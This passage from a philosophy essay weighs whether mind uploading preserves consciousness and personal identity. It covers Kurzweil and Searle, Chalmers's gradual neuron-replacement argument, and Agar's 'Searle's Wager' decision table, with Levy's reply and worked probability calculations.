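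The stomach example does not settle the matter, because an artificial stomach digests by performing real chemistry. Kurzweil's argument requires consciousness to be more like arithmetic, since a simulated calculation is a real calculation, while Searle thinks it is more like digestion. Neither had a test that could decide between these views. Kurzweil says that no objective test for consciousness exists, and that people will accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines will be so convincing. He calls this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument." Today's chatbots can pass short Turing tests, but this does not decide between the two views, because Searle's man in the room would pass them too.

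Chalmers has the best argument on Kurzweil's side. Suppose artificial neurons replace those of a man called Dave one by one, each doing exactly what the old one did. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, Dave might at some point see only in black and white while describing colours perfectly and believing nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that Dave would probably stay conscious throughout.

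Nicholas Agar takes the fading seriously. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies every name she forgets. Her mind would shrink, but she would have no way of noticing because she would never fail at a task. Some patients with brain damage go blind and insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture, whereas Dave would behave perfectly. Chalmers's conclusion is more plausible, but a patient could not confirm it by trying the procedure, because she would report success either way.

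### Agar's wager

Agar argues that uploading, which destroys the biological brain, is irrational as long as a person does not know whether Kurzweil or Searle is right. He calls this argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably does not exist.

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same enhancements |
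| Upload | You live, with far greater enhancements | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse to upload. He expects medicine to have reached longevity escape velocity by the time uploading is possible, so people would be risking very long and healthy lives. He also thinks the extra benefits of uploading would be worth less than they seem. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are equal, because the first million pays for most of what they want. Moderate enhancement would likewise satisfy most of the desires people have now. He makes an exception for people who are already dying, because they have little to lose.

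In *Searle's wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that we cannot live by a rule against doing anything that might kill us, because too many actions might. This is a good answer to Agar's stronger claim, that uploading is irrational for anyone who is not certain of surviving, since driving to a restaurant would be irrational by the same standard. But Agar also says that the probabilities matter, and a 20 per cent risk of death is far greater than the risk of dying on a drive.

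The wager then depends on how good an uploaded life would be. Suppose life without uploading is worth 1 and death is worth 0. If uploading has an 80 per cent chance of success, it is the better bet when the uploaded life is worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. That threshold is low if uploads live far longer than people with biological brains. Agar therefore has to argue that an uploaded life would be barely better than a biological one, and he suspects it might be worse, because a radically enhanced parent might stop caring about her children.

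However, his example leaves out the risk that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. Suppose you think the upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a 50 per cent chance of being you. Your chance of surviving is then 40 per cent, and the uploaded life would have to be worth 2.5 times the life you gave up. The 50 per cent figure is not especially pessimistic, given how divided philosophers are about identity.

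### Three cases

Someone with an ordinary brain implant, such as one that restores hearing or lets her move a cursor, keeps the same brain and nearly all of the same pattern, so the main theories agree that she is still the same person. Agar accepts electronic replacements for peripheral functions, such as processing what we see, but would not replace the parts of the brain responsible for conscious thought.

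Kurzweil predicts that people will link their brains to the cloud, which could make the biological brain a tiny part of the mind without destroying a single neuron. A person would not die when she connected, since her brain would still be working. It is less clear whether she would survive if her brain died decades later and the digital part carried on. If that part was conscious and had long shared her thoughts and memories, losing the brain might be more like a small stroke than a death. This route to survival is better than a backup because it involves no copying. But if only the biological part had ever been conscious, her experience would end with the brain, even though the digital part would still talk as if it were her.

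Gradually replacing the whole brain has a reasonable chance of preserving the person if artificial neurons can support consciousness, which the patient would have to accept without proof. A dying person might reasonably try it, but a healthy person with centuries of life ahead would have good reason to wait.

The chatbot of Kurzweil's father has the weakest claim to be the same person. Chalmers considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI could rebuild a dead person from writings, recordings, genes and other people's memories. Someone who thinks a person can survive as a copy might compare this to waking from a long coma. But the AI would have to reproduce how the person's mind worked, and the records that Fredric Kurzweil left are too incomplete for that. Many different minds could have written the same letters, and nothing in Fredric's life would determine which one the AI picked.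 The result might still comfort his son and interest a granddaughter who never met him, even if it were not Fredric.
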